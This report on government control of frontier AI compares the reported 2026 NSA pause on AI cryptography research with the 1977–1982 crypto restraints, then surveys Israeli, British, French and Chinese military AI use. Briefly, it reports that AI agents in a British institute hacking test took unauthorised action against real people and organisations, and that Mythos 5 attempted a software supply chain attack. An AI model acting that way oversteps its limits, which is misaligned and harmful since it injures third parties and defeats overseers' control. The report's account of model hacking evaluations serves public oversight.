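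Publishing the method while hiding the questions would help more. CAISI did this with PortBench, as NIST had done for decades in DARPA's language evaluations. For hacking tests, the NSA could publish the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and a few worked examples. It could release old tasks once the software's makers had patched the flaws. A developer could then run a similar test and notice if the official result was far off.

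If the NSA also published the pass mark, companies could aim just below it, so it might have to stay secret or change periodically. Tests of a model's nuclear knowledge would remain more secret than tests of its hacking ability, because a software flaw can be patched but a weapon design can't be made harmless. The NNSA could still publish error rates, as Anthropic did for the classifier, along with the number of harmless examples used to calculate them.

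None of this would give a company a way to challenge a wrong result. The government could let a developer with a clearance see its own score and ask a second team to repeat the test, but under section 5(c) no company could enforce this in court. Congress could create a right that companies could enforce. A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July has a section on testing frontier models before public release, and a right to a second test would fit there.

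## Requests to hold back cryptographic research, 1977–1982 and 2026

The NSA's benchmark measures what a nearly finished model can do. In the autumn of 2026 the agency reportedly went further and asked three AI companies to stop researching whether their models could break encryption in everyday use. It had tried to restrain cryptographers outside government once before, between 1977 and 1982, when it sought to see academics' papers before they were published. Much of that earlier effort is now on record.

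### The discovery of public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in cipher first had to share a secret key, usually by meeting or by trusting a courier. In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman, the Stanford critics of the DES key, published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which proposed giving each user two keys, one public and one private. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could read it. They also described how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. They did not yet have a complete cipher that used public and private keys in this way.

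Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one in the spring of 1977, now called RSA. The user picks two prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product *n* along with another number *e*. The sender writes the message as a number *m*, raises it to the power *e*, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder, *c*. The user, who knows the primes, can calculate a number *d* that reverses this:

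*c* = *m*^*e* mod *n* and *m* = *c*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. With the primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 will work. The message 4 becomes 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, and 31^7 leaves a remainder of 4 again. Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11, but no published method does the same for a well-chosen product of 600 digits in a practical time. RSA is therefore only as strong as that problem is hard, and a discovery in pure mathematics could weaken every system that uses it.

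### Meyer's letter

In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA and offered the full paper to any reader who sent a stamped envelope, and thousands did. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Diffie and Hellman's work, had by then received a letter dated 7 July from a member, J. A. Meyer. He warned that American export law treated cryptography as a munition, so sending journals abroad, or giving a talk to foreigners at a symposium planned for October at Cornell University, might require a licence.

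Meyer wrote as a private citizen, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee that investigated DES concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. His letter still led the IEEE to leave its authors to check the law for themselves, and MIT to stop mailing out the RSA paper for some months while its lawyers examined the question. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman but were less sure they could defend his students, so he presented two of the students' papers himself at Cornell.

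In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional if officials used them to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas. The government left the rules in place, and the opinion became widely known only when a House committee held hearings in 1980. Until then, cryptographers worried that the government could use the rules to stop them from publishing.

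### The secrecy order on Davida's invention

The government had firmer legal power over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. An inventor who violates the order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

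George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. A group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a scrambler for telephones and radios also received an order in April, which the government did not withdraw until October.

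The act has a large gap because it covers only patent applicants. Davida could have published his design without asking anyone. The act also works badly once an idea has spread. In 1987 the Army obtained an order covering a method by Shamir and two colleagues in Israel for proving one's identity without revealing a secret. They had already lectured on it in several countries, and the government soon dropped the order.

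### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, thought the agency needed the researchers' cooperation. In January 1979 he took the unusual step of giving a public speech, in which he described a "very real and critical danger" from unrestrained discussion of cryptology. Foreign governments might learn to choose ciphers the NSA could not read, and published methods of attack might expose weaknesses in America's own codes.

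Funding was another means of control. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that paid for much academic research, told Adleman that it would not fund part of his project because the NSA wanted to fund it. He refused the NSA's money because an agency that pays for research may be able to classify it. Inman telephoned to placate him, and the foundation funded that part after all.

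The American Council on Education, which represents universities, had assembled a Public Cryptography Study Group at Inman's request. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered a compulsory scheme but in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publication, and the agency would explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee on which the NSA's appointees would be a minority.

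Only Davida dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that any published paper had done harm, and that restraint would damage the research on which ordinary people's privacy depended. He wrote that the agency could do its job "the old-fashioned way", by staying ahead of others.

By most accounts, authors sent in dozens of papers over the first few years, and the NSA asked for changes to only a handful. It published no list of the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them protected a real secret. The agency may have asked for changes so rarely because it was restrained, or because people with alarming results did not submit them.

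The system faded because it depended on a small community's goodwill, and the community grew. Regular conferences began in California in 1981 and in Europe in 1982, and foreign authors had no reason to consult the NSA. Inman left for the CIA in 1981. In January 1982 he warned scientists that a "tidal wave" of public anger over lost technology would bring harsher laws if they did not cooperate. No such laws followed, and that September a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that the country gained more security from achievement than from secrecy. In 1985 President Reagan declared in directive NSDD-189 that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. When the NSA objected to a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox in 1989, someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

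### What GCHQ had kept secret

In December 1997 GCHQ revealed that its staff had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis had shown it was possible, Clifford Cocks had found essentially the RSA cipher, and Malcolm Williamson had found the method for agreeing on a key.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | Outside government | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
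| A cipher based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

GCHQ's secrecy delayed wider knowledge of public-key cryptography by less than seven years. The practical loss to the public was probably smaller still, because computers in the early 1970s were too slow to make much use of it. GCHQ lost more, because the method looked too expensive to use and no outsiders could make it cheaper or find new uses for it. Diffie and Hellman saw at once that a private key could also sign a document, but GCHQ's released papers do not mention signatures. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him, "you people did much more with it than we did."

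The intervals also show how long a mathematical secret may last when a few talented outsiders are looking for the same thing. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for much longer, from 1974 until about 1990, but DES already resisted that attack, so their silence did not leave DES users exposed.

### The findings and the reported pause in 2026

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI in the summer of 2026 that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. One fear was that China would steal and use the work. VandeHei named no sources and did not know whether every company had complied.

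Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article, cites two anonymous people who said all three companies had paused cryptographic research at the NSA's request. They said Google had nearly halted its research in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA had also shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to search for weaknesses, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

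*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the story emerged. The Information reported OpenAI's pause, the New York Times attributed pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA, and Axios and Reuters followed on 6 December. The four outlets agree on the main point, but they may have relied on some of the same people.

The discoveries are well established. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government of new findings that weaken some of the encryption now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the statement, which urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. This type of encryption rests on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that those operators already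 faced a deadline of 1 January under the agency's existing timetable. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, issued a supporting statement the same night.

Britain confirmed the news a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, told reporters, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The Americans had told his agency about it through classified channels. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

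In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", which confirms official influence over publication. They do not mention a pause, but they politely object to the idea, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

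OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when".

On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI but, as DiMolfetta noted, did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Its statement could be true of AI in general even if one line of research has stopped. The version quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) describes the agency's work with the companies as a defence against foreign spies who "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the NSA did not immediately respond to further questions.

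If there was a pause, it did not stop all publication. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, requiring a quantum computer, on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. If its cryptographic work had been on hold since October, the researchers had either finished this part before then or received permission to continue.

### What nobody has disclosed

Neither the governments nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". If he meant both are affected, the discoveries have weakened the ciphers that grew out of the academic work of 1976 and 1977. But he may only have been giving cautious advice, since quantum computers threaten both anyway.

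Outsiders also do not know how severe the weaknesses are, because the word "weaknesses" could cover both impractical and practical attacks. Designers commonly aim for a system that takes at least 2^128 operations to break. A discovery that cut the work to 2^100 operations would astonish mathematicians, but the attack would still take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second. If the discovery cut the work to 2^70 operations, the same machine would finish in 20 minutes.

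The available evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have moved their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain, which also has classified information, has kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. The difference may reflect how quickly each can switch more than how worried each is, because the companies control most of their own software and a country does not.

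The exact dates of the discoveries are also secret, as are the terms of any pause and its end date. Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involves quantum computers.

### How the two episodes differ

| | 1977–1982 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery | Academics designing new ciphers | Companies whose unreleased models helped find weaknesses in existing ones |
| Means of control | Export rules, secrecy orders on patents, then voluntary review | A reported request and proposed rules of unknown legal force |
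| People to persuade | Researchers, editors and universities in many places | The managers of three companies |
| Government money | Mostly grants from a civilian foundation | All three have sold models to the Pentagon or its agencies |
| Risk of theft | Low, since authors wanted to publish anyway | High, according to the NSA |
| Replacing weak encryption | Little civilian encryption yet in use | Years of work across the internet |

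The first row matters most. Publishing RSA gave people a new way to protect themselves, and the main loser was an agency that wanted to read their messages. Publishing an attack on RSA would instead expose its users until they had replaced it. The success of open publication in the 1970s is therefore a weak argument for publishing an attack in 2026.

A request is also far easier to make now. In 1981 the NSA had to persuade a whole profession, any member of which could ignore it. Three companies can now stop most of the leading American work with a few internal emails, and they have reasons to agree. They want government contracts, and in June they saw the Commerce Department take Mythos 5 off the market with a letter. Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon in court. There is no evidence that officials made any threat over cryptography.

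The government's proposals seem to rely on more legal power than it has. President Obama's 2009 classification order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they could not simply classify a company's theorem. To keep it secret, they would need a contract, an export rule or a new statute. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion would be an obstacle to a rule against publishing, but NSDD-189 would help the companies little because it excludes proprietary research. If a company complied with a request, courts would have nothing to review.

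### How long silence can help

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test for when to replace encryption. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the system, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read later. A company that sends ten-year secrets and needs four years to switch is safe only if the attack is at least 14 years away. Silence about a method can increase *z* by keeping it from attackers. A public warning can reduce *y* by making people hurry.

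The case for temporary silence is that publishing the method would help attackers immediately, while replacing a cipher takes far longer than the 90 days that software makers usually get to patch a flaw. Whitehouse said about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and each month of delay allows more of the rest to be protected. Publishing now would mostly help those who can afford the computing power, probably other governments.

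But keeping a finding secret can gain only as much time as rivals need to discover the same thing. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." GCHQ's secrets lasted three to seven years when its competitors were a few academics. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind, while CAISI's estimate was about eight months. Even eight months would cover only a sixth of the time between the NSA's warning and Britain's 2030 deadline.

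Publishing attacks has also worked when they improved gradually. A challenge to factor a 129-digit number accompanied the RSA paper in 1977. Rivest thought it would take 40 quadrillion years, but about 600 volunteers did it in 1994 with computers connected over the internet. This harmed almost nobody, because mathematicians had published each improvement in factoring and engineers had already moved to longer keys. If the mathematicians had kept their progress secret, people would have continued to trust short keys.

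The compromise of early December was therefore reasonable. The NSA and the companies warned everyone of the problem, identified the replacement and withheld the method. They should also name the affected algorithms by a fixed date. A hospital with two engineers needs to know which of its systems to replace first, and any well-funded attacker will already have guessed RSA and elliptic curves from Prince's remark.

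Pausing the research is much harder to defend. The weakness remains when a company stops looking, and a rival may be left to find the next one alone. According to one of Reuters's sources, Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, or two-thirds of a 90-day lead. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts think such controls would damage national security. The best argument for a pause is that an attack could be stolen, which would be worse than leaving it undiscovered. That risk would justify stopping for a few weeks while a company moved the work to isolated computers and gave fewer people access, but not an open-ended halt.

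A clearance rule would also cause problems because the companies employ experts from many countries. One of Reuters's sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work. Such a rule would have been difficult for several of the people who built the field, including Shamir, an Israeli who was working at MIT when he helped invent RSA.

A compulsory first look would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because it could use each finding to read foreign messages until publication and would therefore have a reason to delay publication. It is unclear whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, designed for flaws in products, would cover a mathematical weakness. The voluntary system of 1981 at least gave authors an explanation, an appeal to a committee outside the NSA's control, and the right to refuse. None of these protections appears in press accounts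 of the 2026 proposals, and neither does a date on which a company could publish without the agency's agreement.

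## Israel, Britain, France and China

The NSA could make its request about encryption research to three companies, all subject to American law. Security agencies in other countries rarely have such companies at home. Israel's signals intelligence unit rented foreign servers and built its own model, Britain tests American firms' models, France has signed an agreement with a French developer, and the Chinese military can download models without asking anyone.

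### Unit 8200's language model

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's counterpart to the NSA. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the army set up an intelligence team to find uses for language models. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit install it on a closed internal network. The refusal probably came before the Gaza war began in October 2023, while OpenAI's usage policy still banned military uses.

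Language was another obstacle, because commercial models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers but not the dialects Palestinians speak on the telephone. The internet has few transcripts of such speech, but Unit 8200 had many recordings, so it decided to train its own model. Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, so even ordinary calls were useful for training. One source put the training material at 100 billion Arabic words, which came partly from surveillance. Reservists from the technology industry supplied expertise the unit lacked. Ori Goshen, a founder of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project.

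Three security sources confirmed that the model exists, and the officer in charge had described it at a conference in Tel Aviv. The unit was still training it in late 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether anyone had started using it.

The system was meant to answer questions about particular people. Goshen said that an officer could use such a system to find out whether two people had ever met, but conceded that the answers often make no sense. In the West Bank, the army can hold a Palestinian without charge for six months at a time, on evidence it does not disclose. Someone detained because of a false answer might never learn of it or be able to dispute it. The army replied that its use of technology follows "a rigorous process led by professionals".

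OpenAI refused to give the Israeli army access to its models, but before long the army bought access through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

### The calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 also used Azure to store the calls it intercepted. Its own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the calls of the whole Palestinian population. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes the project using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources, some of whom said its goal was "a million calls an hour".

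By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Other army units also rented space, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the stored calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance.

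Microsoft said that it had not known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. An intelligence source doubted that the company's Israeli managers did not know. The source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the managers knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio.

The investigation appeared on 6 August 2025. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of it and had switched off some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used only Microsoft's own business records. These included what staff had written about the account, and showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. The reviewers did not open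 any of the ministry's files, so they did not listen to any recorded calls.

Smith attributed this limit to the company's promises about customers' privacy. Unlike Anthropic on a classified American network, Microsoft owned the servers and could cut the customer off, but it had promised not to look at the content it needed to decide when to do so. Its terms of service already banned mass surveillance of civilians. The calls had reportedly been arriving since 2022, and Microsoft acted only after journalists found sources with information that Smith acknowledged the company could not get itself.

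By the time Microsoft cut off the unit's access, 50 days after the August article, most or all of the recordings had probably gone. A Guardian report, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, found that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

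Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026) left the findings unchanged. In it, the company promised stricter checks before national security contracts and clearer guidance for employees, among other changes. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the summary omits the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, investigators had examined whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Azure.

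Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that a company in Microsoft's position may be the only effective outside check on a spy agency, since courts tend to defer to the government on security. But he also notes that if Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to the use of its cloud, it is unclear why it should keep supplying Word and Windows to the same people. He adds that agencies that fear being cut off suddenly may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones.

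Israel has so far changed companies instead. Globes reported in May 2026 that, by some estimates, defence units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, whose agreements with the state are believed to make cancellation difficult. If so, Israel's contracts give it roughly what President Trump's June memorandum demands of American vendors, which is that they not disable the systems they supply to security agencies. Microsoft's decision enforced its own rule but seems to have had little effect on Unit 8200. Berger cites Israeli military officials who said the unit had backed up the data and lost no operational capability.

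### The British institute that publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute is a civilian body within the government's science and technology department, but it has close ties to GCHQ, which contributes people and expertise. Adam Beaumont, its interim director, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, and by 2024 the head of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, sat on its advisory board. The institute's roughly 100 employees include former intelligence officers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The institute runs the tests and publishes the findings under its own name, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre uses the results to advise businesses.

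*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows how much the AI Security Institute tells the public. The April 2026 test used two kinds of task. In "capture the flag" puzzles, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

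| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 attempts |

The last row comes from a May update quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three takeovers to six could be due to chance, because each version made only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes almost one time in five. Results on a second network are better evidence of progress, since the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts and the April version never did.

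The institute acknowledged that its test could overstate or understate the danger. Its networks had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company might be much harder to attack. But each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. Skeptics can tell which conditions to change to check the result, which they cannot do with the NSA's benchmark.

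It is harder to establish what the institute withholds, because it does not seem to have published a general rule. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding paper, argues that only governments can test for some dangers, since the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute has said that it got models to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons, which it would be reckless to publish. The institute has published other findings late. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight. At the new rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. By the time the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* made the estimate public that spring, two newer models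 had outpaced that rate.

The institute has also disclosed an embarrassing accident that an intelligence agency could have kept secret. In 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why one of them, Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply chain attack, according to the AI Security Institute's list of its work.

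Publishing the results has a drawback, since foreign intelligence services can read them too. But the Mythos report does not disclose any unpatched flaws or working attacks.

### France's agreement with Mistral

France is unusual in Europe because it has a large model developer of its own, Mistral AI. The armed forces ministry signed a preliminary agreement with the company in March 2025. In January 2026 the ministry announced a three-year framework agreement, run by its defence AI agency, AMIAD (Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*). The bodies that may use Mistral's models, software and services include the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service (Marchandon, 2026, *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The models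 will run on French infrastructure.

A framework agreement lets these bodies place orders on agreed terms. Like the ceiling of an American contract, it does not show how much they have bought or whether anyone finds the models useful. The ministry and Mistral also do research together. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) mentions robotics and embedded systems, which put a model inside equipment, and presents the work as a way to protect "France's technological independence".

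Microsoft's cut-off and the Mythos 5 shutdown have strengthened the argument for a national supplier, since the American order behind the shutdown applied to allies too. A French headquarters that relied on either company's product could have lost it overnight for reasons unrelated to France. If Mistral objected to a military use, the ministry would at least be arguing with a company under French law, and the ministry would still have the machines.

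Independence from foreign suppliers limits the choice of models. The two that broke the British institute's trend for hacking ability in spring 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a French cyber unit limited to Mistral would have had neither. Independence is also incomplete, since Mistral relies on American chips to train its models. For summarising staff reports or translating documents, a somewhat weaker model that nobody can withdraw may be the better choice. That choice is much harder to justify for finding software flaws, where an opponent with a stronger model may find them first. France could use a national supplier for summaries and translation and buy a foreign model for finding flaws, if the seller were allowed to sell it.

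### DeepSeek in Chinese military documents

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use them without the company's cooperation. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that developers release such models under various licences. A licence could forbid military use, but the developer could not detect a breach on an army's own computers.

Most of the public evidence comes from Chinese purchasing notices. An October 2025 Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post found DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders from that year. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for tools based on them over six months. In the most specific example, from March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province sought a practice network for hackers. The unit required "intelligent integration with DeepSeek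 and other large models" and listed "intelligent attack" among the functions, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes from patents and research papers that Chinese military intelligence very likely uses both Chinese models and foreign ones, including some from Meta. In December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on training a military model with intercepts, agents' reports and satellite data. This resembles Unit 8200's project with Arabic, which demonstrably existed, but the patent application may describe something that nobody has built.

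Tenders have a similar weakness. A notice proves that a unit wanted a product, but even a signed contract does not prove that the product arrived or worked. The PLA also has good reason to keep its most sensitive purchases off a public website, so the notices may overstate routine uses and miss the important ones. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a South China Morning Post report that the military is using DeepSeek, but only for non-combat tasks.

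The sources are also not fully independent of one another. Jamestown gave Reuters its findings early, and Reuters could not verify all of the tenders. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA requests, comes from the same Georgetown University centre as the Anhui example, and both argue for limits on China's access to American chips. The documents are the PLA's own, so this does not make them false, but researchers who want tighter export controls have little reason to dwell on tenders that came to nothing. DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters's questions.

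There is therefore good evidence that parts of the PLA have sought DeepSeek-based tools, but how much these tools have changed its operations is unknown. How good the tools could be is easier to judge, because anyone can test the same weights. The British institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another recent Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. An American company's refusal to sell to the Chinese military may therefore delay the military's access to similar capabilities by about half a year, and it makes no difference for tasks that last year's models already do well enough.

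### Europe's exemptions and the law that remains

The EU's AI Act regulates risky uses of AI in detail, but it does not cover the French army's use of Mistral. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who operates the system, so it covers a private contractor as well as the ministry that hired it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence is subject to public international law.

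The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act still applies to Mistral's sales to civilian customers. It would also apply if the army lent its system to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation. This boundary is hard to enforce. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told Tech Policy Press, for its article *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that the Act does not explicitly address systems with both military and civilian uses, and that some companies supply both armies and police forces.

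The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation to which Britain still belongs, has its own AI convention, which Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. It also allows governments to exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. Governments already had those obligations, so the convention adds very little to the rules a spy agency must follow.

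Older law still applies, however. The European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain and France, and in 2021 its court ruled that Britain's former bulk interception system had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised the warrants. The laws of war apply to any strike, whatever software helped to plan it. National surveillance laws also remain in force, including Britain's requirement that a judicial commissioner approve warrants.

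EU data protection law can reach further than the AI Act. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the EU's Court of Justice interprets security exceptions narrowly, and in 2020 it limited them to activities that governments carry out without involving private companies. If a French agency intercepts radio signals with its own antennas and analyses them on its own computers, EU law largely doesn't apply. But when the agency makes a telephone company hand over customer records, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply, and the article argues that an AI system processing those records must comply with them too.

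The location of Unit 8200's recordings mattered because foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict their services, as Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022. In December 2025 an activist group complained to the Irish data protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft in Europe and said it was assessing the case (AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025)). The group cited Microsoft employees' allegations that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). A year later, two groups filed a complaint in the Netherlands about data from an Israeli government app that Palestinians use (i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026)).

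European regulators can intervene only while the data is in Europe or a company they supervise is processing it. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. A country that keeps its servers at home therefore avoids foreign laws as well as foreign companies' rules.

### What varies and what recurs

| | Supplier's power to refuse | Published evaluation | Ownership |
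|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Real in 2025, reportedly weaker under the newer cloud contracts | None of the unit's own model | Own model, American clouds |
| Britain | Developers give the institute access voluntarily | Detailed, with methods and limits | Mostly American models |
| France | Unclear, since the detailed terms are not public | None known for military use | French models on French infrastructure |
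| China | None once the weights are public | None from the military, though outsiders can test the weights | Mostly Chinese models |

The American dispute over who sets limits on use can therefore arise only where a supplier has something the agency cannot easily get elsewhere and is able to withhold it. Microsoft could withhold what it supplied, but the agency could easily get it elsewhere. Anthropic met both conditions for a while, and DeepSeek meets neither.

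Agencies in very different political systems want a model that runs on machines no outsider can switch off. Israel is pursuing this through contracts and its own training, France through a domestic company, and China through open weights. The United States has used a presidential memorandum. There is little sign that any of them copied another; they share a problem, and this was the obvious solution.

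The spread of testing is easier to trace. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in 2024 to test models together. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Britain has also agreed to share findings with Australia's institute, and The Star describes Britain's work as a blueprint for other governments.

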